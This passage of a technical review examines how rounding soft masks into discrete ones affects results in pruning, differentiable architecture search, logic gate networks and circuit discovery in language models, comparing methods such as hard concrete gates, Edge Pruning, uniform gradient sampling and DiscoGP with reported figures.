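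The hard concrete gate combines the two relaxations described earlier. Some draws are discrete, as in a sampling relaxation, and others are blends, so the guarantee of no relaxation gap doesn't apply. The noise discourages intermediate values during training, because no setting of log α holds a gate steadily at 0.5. But the test-time rule can set a gate to exactly 0.5, which produces a blended network that rarely or never ran during training.

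Savarese, Silva and Maire (2020), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, applied hard concrete gates to individual weights of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20. When they removed the noise at the end, accuracy was close to random guessing once more than 90 percent of the weights were gone. Sampling several masks and keeping the one that performed best improved the results drastically at high sparsity. A possible reason for the low accuracy without sampling is that a gate with log α = −2.5 is nonzero in 29 percent of training draws but always closed at test time. If thousands of gates have values like this, the network may have learned to depend on some of them being open.

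Even with sampled masks, the method did poorly in their comparison, where it could remove only 18.2 percent of VGG-16's weights and 13.6 percent of ResNet-20's while staying within two percentage points of the original accuracy. A simple method that gradually removes the smallest weights reached 98 and 86 percent. Louizos and colleagues had designed their experiments around whole neurons and channels, so the comparison tested their gates in a different setting.

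### Continuous sparsification

Savarese and colleagues replaced the random gate with a deterministic one that hardens over time. Each weight gets a trainable number s and a mask value

m = σ(βs).

The β in this formula multiplies s, so it is an inverse temperature, although the method is often described as raising the temperature. Training starts at β = 1, where the mask changes gradually with s. As β increases, the curve gets steeper and approaches a step from 0 for negative s to 1 for positive s. In most of the experiments, β rose exponentially from 1 to 200.

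If a weight's s stays at 0.05, its mask value is 0.51 at the start of training, 0.67 halfway through (where β is about 14) and 0.99995 at the end. If s stays at −0.05, the mask value goes from 0.49 to 0.00005. Rounding either final value has almost no effect. But if s stays at 0.005, the mask value ends at 0.73, and rounding it to 1 increases it by more than a third. Savarese and colleagues always apply the exact step at the end, because a fractional mask would also contain information about the sizes of the weights.

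As β increases, decisions also become harder to change. The slope of the mask with respect to s is βm(1 − m). At s = 0.05 the slope is 0.25 at the start and 3.1 halfway, but only 0.009 at the end. Once a gate has closed, the gradient that could reopen it is almost zero, even if other gates have since changed in ways that would make the gate useful. Savarese and colleagues therefore reset β to 1 before running another round, so that the procedure can remove more weights.

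For any fixed set of nonzero values of s, the soft loss approaches the discrete loss as β grows, so the rounding gap disappears in the limit. But gradient descent may still not have found the best mask. A gate may have closed early because of the values the other gates had at the time.

The method pruned well, removing 99.6 percent of VGG-16's weights and 94.4 percent of ResNet-20's within the same two-point limit. But these figures don't isolate the effect of rounding, because Savarese and colleagues fixed the masks at epoch 160, then trained the remaining weights for another 40 epochs.

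### Fractional gates as rescaled weights

Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies an input x, and the best output would be 0.8x. A gate of 0.4 produces exactly that. With the weight fixed at 2, a binary gate gives either 0 or 2x, and both are wrong. The soft network uses the gate to rescale the weight, which the pruned network can't do without retraining. If retraining is allowed, the gate can open fully and the weight can move to 0.8, so the soft network no longer has an advantage.

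When training adjusts the gates and weights together, a gate's value may say little about whether its weight matters. The following three pairs all produce 0.8x:

| Weight | Gate | Product | After rounding the gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The soft networks are identical, so the task loss is the same for all three pairs of weight and gate. But rounding keeps the weight in the first pair and deletes it in the other two. Rounding up can also do damage. For example, a weight of 1 with a gate of 0.6 contributes 0.6 before rounding and 1 afterward.

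### Training the soft and hard networks together

In *S2HPruner*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied the rounding gap in pruning. They call the network with fractional gates the soft network and the rounded one the hard network. They run both, with the same underlying weights, on every batch of training images.

The masks determine how many channels (parallel feature maps) each layer keeps. Suppose a layer has four channels, and the relaxation assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to keeping the first one, two, three or four. Each channel's mask value is the probability that the layer keeps that channel, so the four values are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The threshold is their average, 0.65, so the hard network keeps the first two channels, while the soft network uses 2.6 on average.

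Training combines three objectives. The soft network should classify the images correctly, the expected amount of computation should match a target, and the hard network's predictions should match the soft network's. Lin and colleagues measure the mismatch between the predictions by KL divergence. They let it adjust the mask and the weights as used in the hard network, but not the weights as used in the soft network, because otherwise the stronger soft network would learn to imitate the weaker hard one. Without this restriction, the hard network's accuracy fell from 79.77 to 65.55 percent.

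Those results are for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The target was 15 percent of the original computation. The soft network reached 80.14 percent accuracy and the hard network 79.77 percent, so the rounding gap was 0.37 percentage points. In four runs with different random seeds, the hard network's accuracy was between 79.68 and 79.80 percent.

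Lin and colleagues then disabled parts of the training to see what each contributed:

| Training of the masks and weights | Hard network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.77% |
| Mask not adjusted to reduce the mismatch | 78.30% |
| Mask not adjusted to improve the soft network | 78.77% |
| Mask adjusted only to meet the computation target | 77.69% |
| Weights not trained for the hard network | 3.95% |

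Choosing the mask without considering performance or mismatch lowered accuracy by about two points, while leaving the weights untrained for the hard network lowered it by almost 76. The gap is therefore only 0.37 points mainly because the weights learned to work in both networks. The choice of mask still helps somewhat by itself. When Lin and colleagues trained the selected architecture from scratch, it reached 77.65 percent, compared with 76.46 to 76.96 percent for three randomly pruned architectures that use the same amount of computation.

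To test whether the hard network could catch up later, they also trained a soft network alone for 500 epochs and then fine-tuned both networks together. After 10 epochs of fine-tuning, the soft network had 79.91 percent accuracy and the hard one 76.42 percent, a gap of 3.49 points. After 250 epochs the gap was 0.33 points. After 500 the hard network was slightly ahead, at 79.46 percent against 79.31 percent, partly because the soft network's accuracy had fallen. Since the gap can shrink without the hard network improving, the hard network's accuracy is the better measure.

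The paper's other comparison of gaps is less informative because it measures each hard network against whatever supervised it. Lin and colleagues report a much smaller output mismatch for their method than for two alternatives, but they compared their own hard network with the soft network, and they compared the one from an alternative similar to straight-through training with the correct labels. Accuracy can be compared directly across the methods, and it was 79.77 percent for their joint method and 77.13 percent for the straight-through alternative.

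### Architecture search

The largest reported rounding losses come from differentiable architecture search, which uses gradient descent to design a neural network. DARTS, the best-known method, builds a large search network in which each connection applies several candidate operations, such as convolution, pooling or copying, to its input. Each connection then adds up the operations' outputs, using weights that sum to 1. After training, DARTS keeps the operations and connections with the largest weights and discards the rest. Researchers normally retrain the selected network from scratch.

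*Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) reports a search network with 87.87 percent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Keeping only the strongest operations and two incoming connections per node, with the other trained parameters unchanged, reduced the accuracy to 10.34 percent, about what random guessing would give.

According to the paper, every operation has learned to process a blend. When selection removes part of the blend, the next operation receives an input unlike those it trained on, and the resulting errors accumulate through the network. Performance drops most when the discarded options still had moderate weights, and several papers report that they usually do. *GOLD-NAS* (2020) reports that the best way to fit the training data is to keep all the operations, since almost every one contributes something. *DNAD* (2025) likewise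 finds that search networks tend to keep all the weights moderate. In this case the fractional network is the better one, and more training would not necessarily make it discrete.

*GOLD-NAS* also points out that a search network can fit the training data well even if its architecture weights stay at their random starting values, because the ordinary weights adapt to whatever mixture they are given. A good score before the network is made discrete is therefore not evidence that the operations with the largest architecture weights are useful.

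Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, connected the loss from rounding to the curvature of the validation loss. At a smooth minimum the slope is zero. If H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) and rounding moves the architecture parameters by a vector d, the change in loss is approximately

½ dᵀHd ≤ ½ λ_max‖d‖²,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H, which gives the curvature in the steepest direction. For the same rounding distance, a solution in a wide, flat valley should lose less than one in a narrow valley.

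Zela and colleagues measured the accuracy of search networks before and after selection, without changing the other weights. Accuracy never dropped much when the curvature was low. They also retrained 24 selected architectures from scratch and compared their test errors with the curvature at the end of the search. On one set of candidate operations with CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.867. In that setting, they also tried stopping the search when the curvature rose quickly, which reduced the average test error from 4.66 to 3.05 percent.

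The approximation is only a rough guide to rounding, because the curvature at the soft solution describes the loss nearby and may not describe it at the rounded solution, which isn't close. DARTS computes its operation weights with a softmax, which gives a weight of exactly 1 only if one parameter is infinitely larger than the others. Overfitting could also explain the correlation. Zela and colleagues found that the search network's validation error kept falling while the selected architectures got worse, and they interpret this as overfitting of the architecture parameters to the validation data. That could produce bad architectures even if rounding did no harm.

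Later results add to the evidence against using curvature to predict the accuracy of a retrained network. In *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020), which adds noise during the search, the curvature kept growing on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The resulting networks still matched or outperformed those from methods that restrain curvature. This doesn't contradict the finding about drops immediately after selection, which is a different measurement.

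Retraining can hide an enormous rounding gap. Zela and colleagues report an average test error of 2.91 percent for standard DARTS on CIFAR-10 after retraining, or about 97 percent accuracy. Those runs were separate from the one whose accuracy fell to 10.34 percent after rounding, but they used the same method and dataset. The selected architecture can be good even when the weights inherited from the search network are useless for it. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, says that retraining every candidate separately is the safest remedy but gives up the efficiency that motivated the relaxation.

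### Logic gate networks

Training a logic gate network adjusts only the mixture of logical operations in each unit, so there are no ordinary weights to retrain. Training also replaces the operations with smooth versions, such as the product a·b for "a AND b". Rounding keeps the operation with the largest weight in each unit (argmax).

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the accuracy of such networks before and after rounding on several sets of small images. These results are averages over five runs of a six-layer network:

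| Dataset | Soft test accuracy | Discrete test accuracy | Test gap (points) | Training gap between soft and discrete (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.33% | 98.16% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 97.14% | 97.00% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90.37% | 90.00% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.04% | 50.72% | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.86% | 23.10% | 0.8 | 3.1 |

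The gap is close to zero on the digit-like datasets, so success there is weak evidence that a rounding method will work on harder problems. On CIFAR-10, both versions classified every training image correctly, but rounding lowered accuracy on new images by 1.3 points. Measuring the gap only on the training data would not have revealed this drop.

Yousefi and colleagues trained larger networks, with 6 to 12 layers, on CIFAR-10 and found that the gap was larger and took longer to shrink in the deeper ones. In a trained 12-layer network, about half the units still had mixtures nearly as spread out as at the start. The experiments were limited to 48 GPU hours, and the standard network was still improving at the end, so some of the gap may reflect unfinished training.

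Their remedy is to add random noise when selecting each operation. For each candidate operation, they draw a separate u uniformly between 0 and 1 and add g = −log(−log u), which has a Gumbel distribution, to the operation's score. The unit then uses the operation with the highest total. This selects each operation with exactly the probability that a softmax of the original scores assigns to it. If two operations have scores of 1 and 0, the first is selected 73 percent of the time, and if the scores are 5 and 0, this rises to 99.3 percent.

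During training, the network therefore runs with one operation per unit, as it will after rounding. This is a sampling relaxation in the forward pass. Yousefi and colleagues compute the gradients from the smooth mixture with the same noise, so the method is a form of straight-through estimator. Near ties hurt performance during training because the unit keeps switching operations from one pass to the next, and gradient descent can reduce that variation by making one score clearly the highest. In their 12-layer network, the share of undecided units fell from 49.81 percent to zero, the rounding gap shrank by 98 percent, and training reached the same discrete accuracy about 4.5 times faster.

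Yousefi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation based on curvature. If the forward pass uses the noisy mixture, the expected loss is approximately

loss without noise + (π²/(12τ²)) × tr(H),

where τ is the temperature of the softmax and tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The factor comes from a second-order expansion: Gumbel noise has variance π²/6, dividing it by τ divides the variance by τ², and the expansion contributes the factor ½. Minimizing the noisy loss thus favors flat regions.

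The formula is accurate only when the noise is small compared with τ. The neglected terms grow like 1/τ³, faster than the curvature term, so the approximation is least reliable at the low temperatures where it predicts the strongest smoothing. The formula also assumes a smooth forward pass, whereas the main method uses discrete selections. The experiment that separated the effects of noise and discrete forward passes provides more direct evidence. Noise alone changed both training speed and the gap, and discrete forward passes reduced the gap further while slightly slowing convergence.

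### When argmax is not the best choice

Gerlach used an example of 100 nearly closed gates to show that argmax can miss the best discrete network. Gerlach also looked for better choices in logic gate networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Trying every alternative operation in every unit would require too many runs, so Gerlach estimated the effects from the gradient. Each estimate was the slope of the loss with respect to a unit's output times the change in output that an operation would cause. The estimates worked well for the operation argmax would select. In one network, their rank correlation with the measured change in loss ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, depending on the layer. The spread of a unit's mixture, which researchers often use to decide when a choice is safe, had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.37.

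The same estimate was a poor guide for choosing operations to replace the argmax choice. The operations with the best estimates tended to be those that changed the unit's output most, and an estimate based on a slope is unreliable for large changes. When Gerlach restricted the replacements to small changes, they seemed to outperform argmax on the data used to select them, but the advantage disappeared on separate validation data.

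What did help was rounding before training ended. In one version, Gerlach fixed all the operations at their argmax choices partway through and continued training. In another, each unit was fixed once the gradient estimate had predicted for several checks in a row that doing so would lower the loss. The test accuracies of the final discrete networks were as follows:

| Network | Rounded after training | All units fixed at once, then further training | Units fixed one by one |
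|---|---|---|---|
| Compact-S | 64.63% | 66.41% | 66.25% |
| Compact-M | 67.67% | 69.26% | 69.34% |
| TreeLogicNet-S | 59.29% | 60.50% | 60.76% |
| TreeLogicNet-M | 70.49% | 71.15% | 71.31% |

The improvements of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points show that rounding at the end did not produce the best discrete network available. The simple schedule did about as well as the selective one, so Gerlach attributes much of the gain to further training under discrete computation. The experiments don't show how far any of these networks is from the optimum.

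### From trained networks to frozen models

A researcher looking for a circuit trains a mask but leaves the model's weights frozen, so most of the recovery in the pruning and architecture-search experiments is unavailable. Lin and colleagues needed weights trained for the hard network to get a gap of 0.37 points, and DARTS reaches 97 percent accuracy by discarding the old weights and training new ones. Neither result is evidence that a circuit will hold up as well as these networks did when its mask is rounded.

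The collapse to 10.34 percent doesn't directly apply to masks on a frozen language model either. The search network's weights were trained on blends, so rounding moved the network away from its training conditions. A frozen language model was trained with all its connections fully open. Moving a mask entry from 0.9 to 1 restores the original connection, while a value of 0.5 creates a blend that did not occur in training. Rounding could therefore improve or worsen the model's behavior, depending on which entries become 1 and which become 0.

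Rescaled weights are a more serious problem in a frozen model, where a weight of 2 can't move to 0.8. If a soft mask achieves part of its score by turning components down to a useful strength, a circuit can't reproduce that part, because it either keeps a component at full strength or removes it.

The behavior of the hard concrete gate carries over unchanged, since the fractional range between −2.4 and 2.4 follows from the formula and not from what the network does. Methods that act only on the choices also carry over. A circuit researcher can sample several masks and keep the best, as Savarese and colleagues did, or add noise to penalize undecided entries. Logic gate networks are the closest precedent, because their training also adjusts choices and not weights, although they can become any network that classifies the images well. A researcher can also fix some mask entries early and let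 the others adapt to them, as in Gerlach's experiments, without changing the model's weights.

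## Do soft masks find the circuit that remains after rounding?

Training a soft mask and then rounding it often produces circuits that score well, and several methods that do this now outperform greedy search. Circuit papers rarely report the soft mask's score next to that of the final circuit, so it is much less clear how much rounding lowers the score. Most of the evidence is indirect and concerns where the mask values end up, how much the threshold matters, and whether repeated runs select the same edges.

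### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, has to change how the transformer runs in order to blend edges. Normally each component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and later components read only the total. Once the outputs are summed, a mask cannot reduce one of them for one later component while leaving it unchanged for another. Edge Pruning therefore keeps all earlier outputs in a list and computes a separate blend for each component that reads them. The list takes a lot of memory, and each run on CodeLlama-13B used 32 GPUs for about 35 hours.

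Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty closing enough edges when they trained a mask on the edges alone, so they added a second mask with one value per component. An edge's effective value is its own value times the value of the component it comes from, so when a component's value falls to 0, all its outgoing edges close. Multiplying the values complicates rounding, because if both are 0.6, the effective value is 0.36. Rounding each value separately at 0.5 opens the edge fully, whereas rounding their product would close it.

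Another part of the loss controls how many edges close. If s is the current sparsity (the share of closed edges) and t is the target, it adds

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower this term, while λ₁ and λ₂ are updated to raise it, so the penalty grows for a mask that keeps missing the target. The target rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of the 3,000 steps. Runs usually settled slightly below it, so Bhaskar and colleagues set some targets as high as 1.1, which would require closing more edges than exist. Since no mask can reach such a target, the pressure to close edges lasts until training ends.

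The final threshold keeps a share of entries equal to the average mask value. In Gerlach's network of 100 gates at 0.01 each, this rule would keep one gate, the correct number, as long as the values differed slightly. It doesn't help when the soft mask has the wrong total. In the two-component model, the soft optimum of (0.4875, 0) adds up to about half a component, but the best circuit has two.

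Bhaskar and colleagues tested the rounded circuits on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Juana". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. One of the alternatives, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge and keeps the edges with the highest scores. All the circuits below leave out about 96.6 percent of the edges:

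| Method | KL divergence, 200 training examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 training examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

At this sparsity, ACDC's circuit does worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a KL divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning's circuit does far better, though its predictions still differ from the full model's.

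To test Edge Pruning on models whose circuits are known, Bhaskar and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer. They tested two programs, one that computes the proportion of x's seen so far and one that reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. The list-reversing model needed some tuning first because it was easy to prune too much or too little, which they solved by training for 6,000 steps. In an ordinary language model nobody knows the correct circuit, so researchers have less evidence to guide them when choosing such settings.

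These results show that rounded masks can make good circuits, but they don't show how rounding affected performance. Bhaskar and colleagues don't compare the soft mask with the rounded one in the main results or the appendices, so the soft mask behind the circuit with a KL divergence of 0.25 could have scored better, worse or the same.

### Why blended edges settle in between

Li and Janson warn that if training adjusts the blend values directly, with a penalty on their size, the values are likely to settle at whatever magnitude works best instead of at 0 or 1. They describe these fractional solutions as local minima. The problem is worse in the two-component model, where the fractional solution is the global minimum.

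Li and Janson prefer the sampling relaxation, which optimizes the probability of keeping each edge. By the corner argument, this relaxation has no gap if the penalty is a fixed amount per edge. They also increase the penalty by up to 50 percent for an edge whose components have few other edges in the circuit. This extra penalty is concave in the probabilities, so its value at a fractional solution is at least its average over the circuits that solution could produce. The relaxation gap therefore remains zero.

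Estimating the gradient is the hard part. The slope of the expected loss for one edge is the average difference in loss between keeping the edge and dropping it, but Li and Janson's version of GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, too many to test separately at every step. A standard shortcut is to run random circuits and score each edge by the loss of the circuits that contained it. They found that this gave poor estimates because most of the variation in the loss came from other edges changing at the same time.

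### Uniform gradient sampling

Their own method, uniform gradient sampling, uses blends to measure the effect of a yes-or-no choice. Suppose all the edges but one are fixed, and L(α) is the loss when the remaining edge has blend value α. Then

L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ L′(α) dα.

The left side is the effect of keeping the edge instead of dropping it, and the right side is the average slope over all blend values α from 0 to 1. The slope at a uniformly random α is therefore an unbiased estimate of the effect, however curved the loss is.

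In the two-component model with the second component kept, the loss is 4(α − 1)² + 0.1α + 0.1, where α is the blend value of the first component. The slope rises from −7.9 at α = 0 to +0.1 at α = 1. Its average, −3.9, equals the change in loss from adding the first component, which lowers the loss from 4.1 to 0.2. A method that measured the slope only at α = 1 would get +0.1, which comes entirely from the size penalty, and would mark the first component for removal.

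To save time, Li and Janson measure many edges in the same run. Each edge has a current probability θ of belonging to the circuit, and this probability determines how often the edge is blended, fully kept or dropped:

| θ | Blended, with random α | Fully kept | Fully dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.73 (start of training) | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 98.5% | 0.5% |

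The method assumes that blending many edges at once doesn't distort the estimate for any of them. This holds exactly in the two-component model, where the slope for one component changes linearly with the blend value of the other. It isn't guaranteed in a deep network, and the assumption is weakest at the start, when each run blends about 6,400 edges. It becomes safer as the probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the runs consist almost entirely of discrete circuits. But by then an edge that closed by mistake gets few chances to reopen. With 60 runs per batch, an edge at θ = 0.01 receives no gradient from the task in more than half of the batches.

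By the end of training, all but a few of the parameters had moved far toward "keep" or "drop", so the threshold made little difference. Li and Janson also trained hard concrete masks on edges, as Edge Pruning does. After 10,000 batches, many of the masks' parameters were still near zero, so their gates were about half open.

Those undecided gates didn't seem to matter much for performance. Li and Janson observed that including edges with parameters between −1 and 0.5 generally had no effect, so they dropped every edge below 0.5. With the usual settings, that range corresponds to gate values from about 0.22 to 0.65. This suggests that the rounding gap is small, although they give no figures for it. But whether those edges appear in the circuit depends only on the threshold, which is a concern for anyone who wants to read the circuit as a description.

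Uniform gradient sampling also found better circuits. On indirect object identification, it found a circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220, while the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable score had about twice as many edges. It also outperformed hard concrete masks at every circuit size on both tasks that Li and Janson studied, and the original Edge Pruning code did no better than their hard concrete version. The advantage may come partly from mask values that are closer to 0 or 1, but the methods also estimate gradients differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

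### Replacement values that fit the blend

Optimal ablation replaces a dropped component with the constant that does the least damage. It is based on a distinction between what Li and Janson call deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which gives the model wrong information. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If that component's information is missing, the classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer, and the KL divergence is infinite.

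Only deletion measures what the component contributed. Replacing the component with the best constant can't remove all spoofing, but its expected loss is never higher than that of a random replacement chosen independently of the input, because the random replacement's expected loss is an average over constants.

A soft mask can lead the search to the wrong replacement constant. In the two-component model, where the first component contributes 2 and the target is 1, suppose the second component contributes nothing and the first is half open. With a replacement constant a, the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5a, so the best value of a is 0. If rounding then closes the first component, the output is a itself, and the best value is 1. Keeping a = 0 after rounding gives a squared error of 1, which setting a = 1 would eliminate.

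Li and Janson avoid this by updating a constant only through edges that are fully dropped in the current run. When they evaluate a finished circuit, they also discard the constants from the search and train new ones for another 10,000 batches. This leaves the model's weights alone, but it is still a repair after rounding, and one might worry that well-chosen constants could make almost any set of edges work. They checked this by comparing optimized circuits with random ones of similar size, this time training the constants for only 200 batches:

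| Ablation rule | Names: random circuits | Names: optimized | Years: random circuits | Years: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 1.010 | 0.033 |
| Value from a random input | 6.527 | 1.779 | 2.109 | 0.056 |
| Value from a matched input | 4.264 | 0.191 | 1.785 | 0.021 |
| Optimal constant | 2.723 | 0.176 | 0.900 | 0.029 |

The numbers are KL divergences on the indirect-object task and on the task of completing a war's date range with a later year. Random circuits do far worse under every rule, so the constants alone don't explain the scores. But random circuits are a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't rule out another carefully chosen circuit with different edges that scores equally well.

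The table also shows how much the ablation rule affects a circuit's score. Li and Janson found the same for circuits that earlier researchers had identified by hand. When optimal constants replaced the missing edges, the best circuits of the same size had 29 and 42 percent lower loss than the manually identified ones. Under the other rules, optimized circuits had 70 to 85 percent lower loss with fewer edges. Much of the apparent advantage of automated search therefore depended on the ablation rule.

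### Circuits that run on their own

In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) object to most of the values used to replace dropped edges, because those values can help the circuit. They replace every dropped edge with zero instead. Their method, DiscoGP, trains masks on edges and individual weights together, and they call the resulting selection a sheaf.

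DiscoGP adds noise to each mask parameter, converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and rounds it at 0.5 before running the model. The model never runs on blended activations, so a mask can't score well by using a blend that rounding would remove. The remaining risk is in the search, because DiscoGP uses the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the rounding hadn't happened.

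The loss rewards three things: the selected part should reproduce the model's answers, it should be small, and the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it. Yu and colleagues compared the accuracy of several methods on GPT-2 Small, with all dropped parts set to zero:

| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning | Weight masks only | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 51.6% | 58.3% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
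| Pronoun agrees in number | 81.0% | 95.3% | 87.9% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Noun agrees with "this" or "these", adjective between | 82.4% | 83.5% | 50.3% | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Factual questions | 1.0% | 0.9% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.1% |

Random guessing would score about 50 percent on the first three tasks and close to 0 on the last. Edge Pruning does almost as well as DiscoGP on two tasks but only matches guessing on one of the others. Masking weights alone scores within about two points of DiscoGP on every task, so most of DiscoGP's advantage over edge-based methods on the agreement tasks seems to come from masking weights.

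Masks on weights also have far more freedom than masks on edges. With millions of weights to choose from, a search could assemble a network that does the task differently from the full model. One of the paper's experiments is some evidence against this. Yu and colleagues ran a network containing everything selected for either of two grammar tasks. It scored between 80 and 100 percent on each task, so the selections kept working when other parts of the model were restored.

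Yu and colleagues argue against replacement values by comparing the activations that a dropped edge carried before and after replacement. On the indirect-object task, the average cosine similarity was 0.943 with mean values, 0.996 with values from a corrupted sentence, and 0.597 with random values. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.) They conclude that the usual replacements may retain much of the information the task needs.

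High similarity should be expected here, though, because the corrupted sentence usually differs from the original only in its names, so most of the activation should stay the same. The small part that changes may determine the answer. Li and Janson share the concern that values from a matched sentence can reveal something about the original input, but their single-component results are also evidence against replacing activations with zeros. Zeros did more damage than the best constants, and lost information can't explain the difference, since neither replacement carries any information about the input.

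If the edges outside the circuit are given values from a matched sentence, a good score shows that the selected edges carry what distinguishes the two sentences, while the rest of the model still supplies the grammar and context they share. If the circuit works when those edges are set to zero instead, it can do the task by itself, which is a stronger claim about sufficiency. But a circuit that contains everything specific to the task can still fail the zero test, because the zeros can disrupt later layers.

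### Masks on neurons and features

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains hard concrete masks together on whole blocks, attention heads (the units that move information between words) and single neurons. Each component passes on a blend of its real and corrupted outputs. Because the method masks components instead of edges, it doesn't need a list of earlier outputs, and it used 6.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 33 for Edge Pruning.

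The rounding rule keeps any gate that is more likely than not to be nonzero during training. With the usual hard concrete settings, this includes every gate with a parameter above about −1.6. At that value the fixed gate is only about 0.1 open, so rounding can increase a component's contribution tenfold. Edge Pruning's thresholds would usually have closed the same gate. Haider and colleagues report scores only for the rounded circuits, so the rule's effect on the loss is unknown.

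*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, applies masks to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and ideally each feature stands for one concept. The researchers placed four of these autoencoders in Gemma 9B, about ten layers apart. They trained the masks by continuous sparsification, which gradually makes the masks closer to binary.

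They compared the masks with integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path from a feature's replacement value to its real value. Uniform gradient sampling uses the same integral, but integrated gradients scores each feature only once and keeps those above a threshold, so the kept features may depend on others that were dropped. On a task that required looking up a key in a Python dictionary, integrated gradients recovered less than half of the full model's performance, and the masks did much better. The two methods were closer on subject-verb agreement.

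This circuit also led to a prediction about the full model. Its features appeared to detect repeated words, so the researchers suspected that Gemma was checking whether a name occurred twice instead of whether it was a key. They wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value, then asked for the entry under "Ethan", which should produce an error. The full model assigned 66 percent probability to "1", the start of a number, and only 8 percent to the start of an error message. This is only one prompt, but it tests the whole model, so the result doesn't depend on the ablation rule or on how the mask was rounded.

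### Matching the score or matching the model

A rounded circuit can score about as well as the full model on a task while behaving differently from it. Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B that evaluates expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True" with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges. The circuit was right 79.25 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the full model, but the two agreed in only 90 percent of cases. If both always answered "True" or "False", the circuit must have been right and the model wrong in about 3.6 percent of all cases. Those cases raise the circuit's accuracy even though it fails to reproduce the model's answers in them.

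The node-pruning results have the same problem. On indirect object identification, Haider and colleagues' circuit favored the correct name by 3.20 logits (the model's raw scores for possible next words), almost the same as the full model's 3.18. But its KL divergence from the full model was about 0.6, so the predictions as a whole had changed a good deal. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", their circuit had a slightly better task score than EAP's, but its KL divergence was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for EAP's. On the task with years, their circuit outperformed the full model. Haider and colleagues suggest that pruning removed interference from unnecessary heads. If so, the circuit leaves out interference that is part of how the model behaves.

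Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, separate these two goals. They define faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the difference in logits between two competing answers and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. A circuit with f = 1 has the same logit difference as the model, and f above 1 means that it overshoots. They measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. One metric averages f over the sizes and rewards high performance. The other averages |1 − f| and rewards closeness to the model. If a method scored 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half, the first metric would be a perfect-looking 1, while the second would show an average error of 0.5.

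The benchmark covers four models and four tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues found that two kinds of methods located circuits best: attribution methods, which score edges with gradients or similar estimates, and methods that optimize masks. This is better evidence for soft masks than a comparison on one or two familiar tasks, because the benchmark tests every method on the same data with the same metrics. But it evaluates finished circuits, so we can't tell from a high rank whether a method's soft solution was close to its discrete one.

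### Leaving the circuit soft

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* leaves its soft circuits unrounded, so they have no rounding error. A soft circuit supports the claim that an altered model, with each edge turned down by a given amount, produces output close to the original's. It can also support comparisons, such as how strongly two tasks rely on the same edges.

A soft circuit's good performance doesn't show that the edges with high values could do the task by themselves, or that an edge with a value of 0 plays no part. Both inferences fail in the two-component model. Likewise, if a researcher trains a soft circuit on one model and applies it to another, good performance would show only that the weighting transfers. To claim that the second model uses the same edges, the researcher would still have to round the circuit and test it on that model.

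### Different circuits for the same behavior

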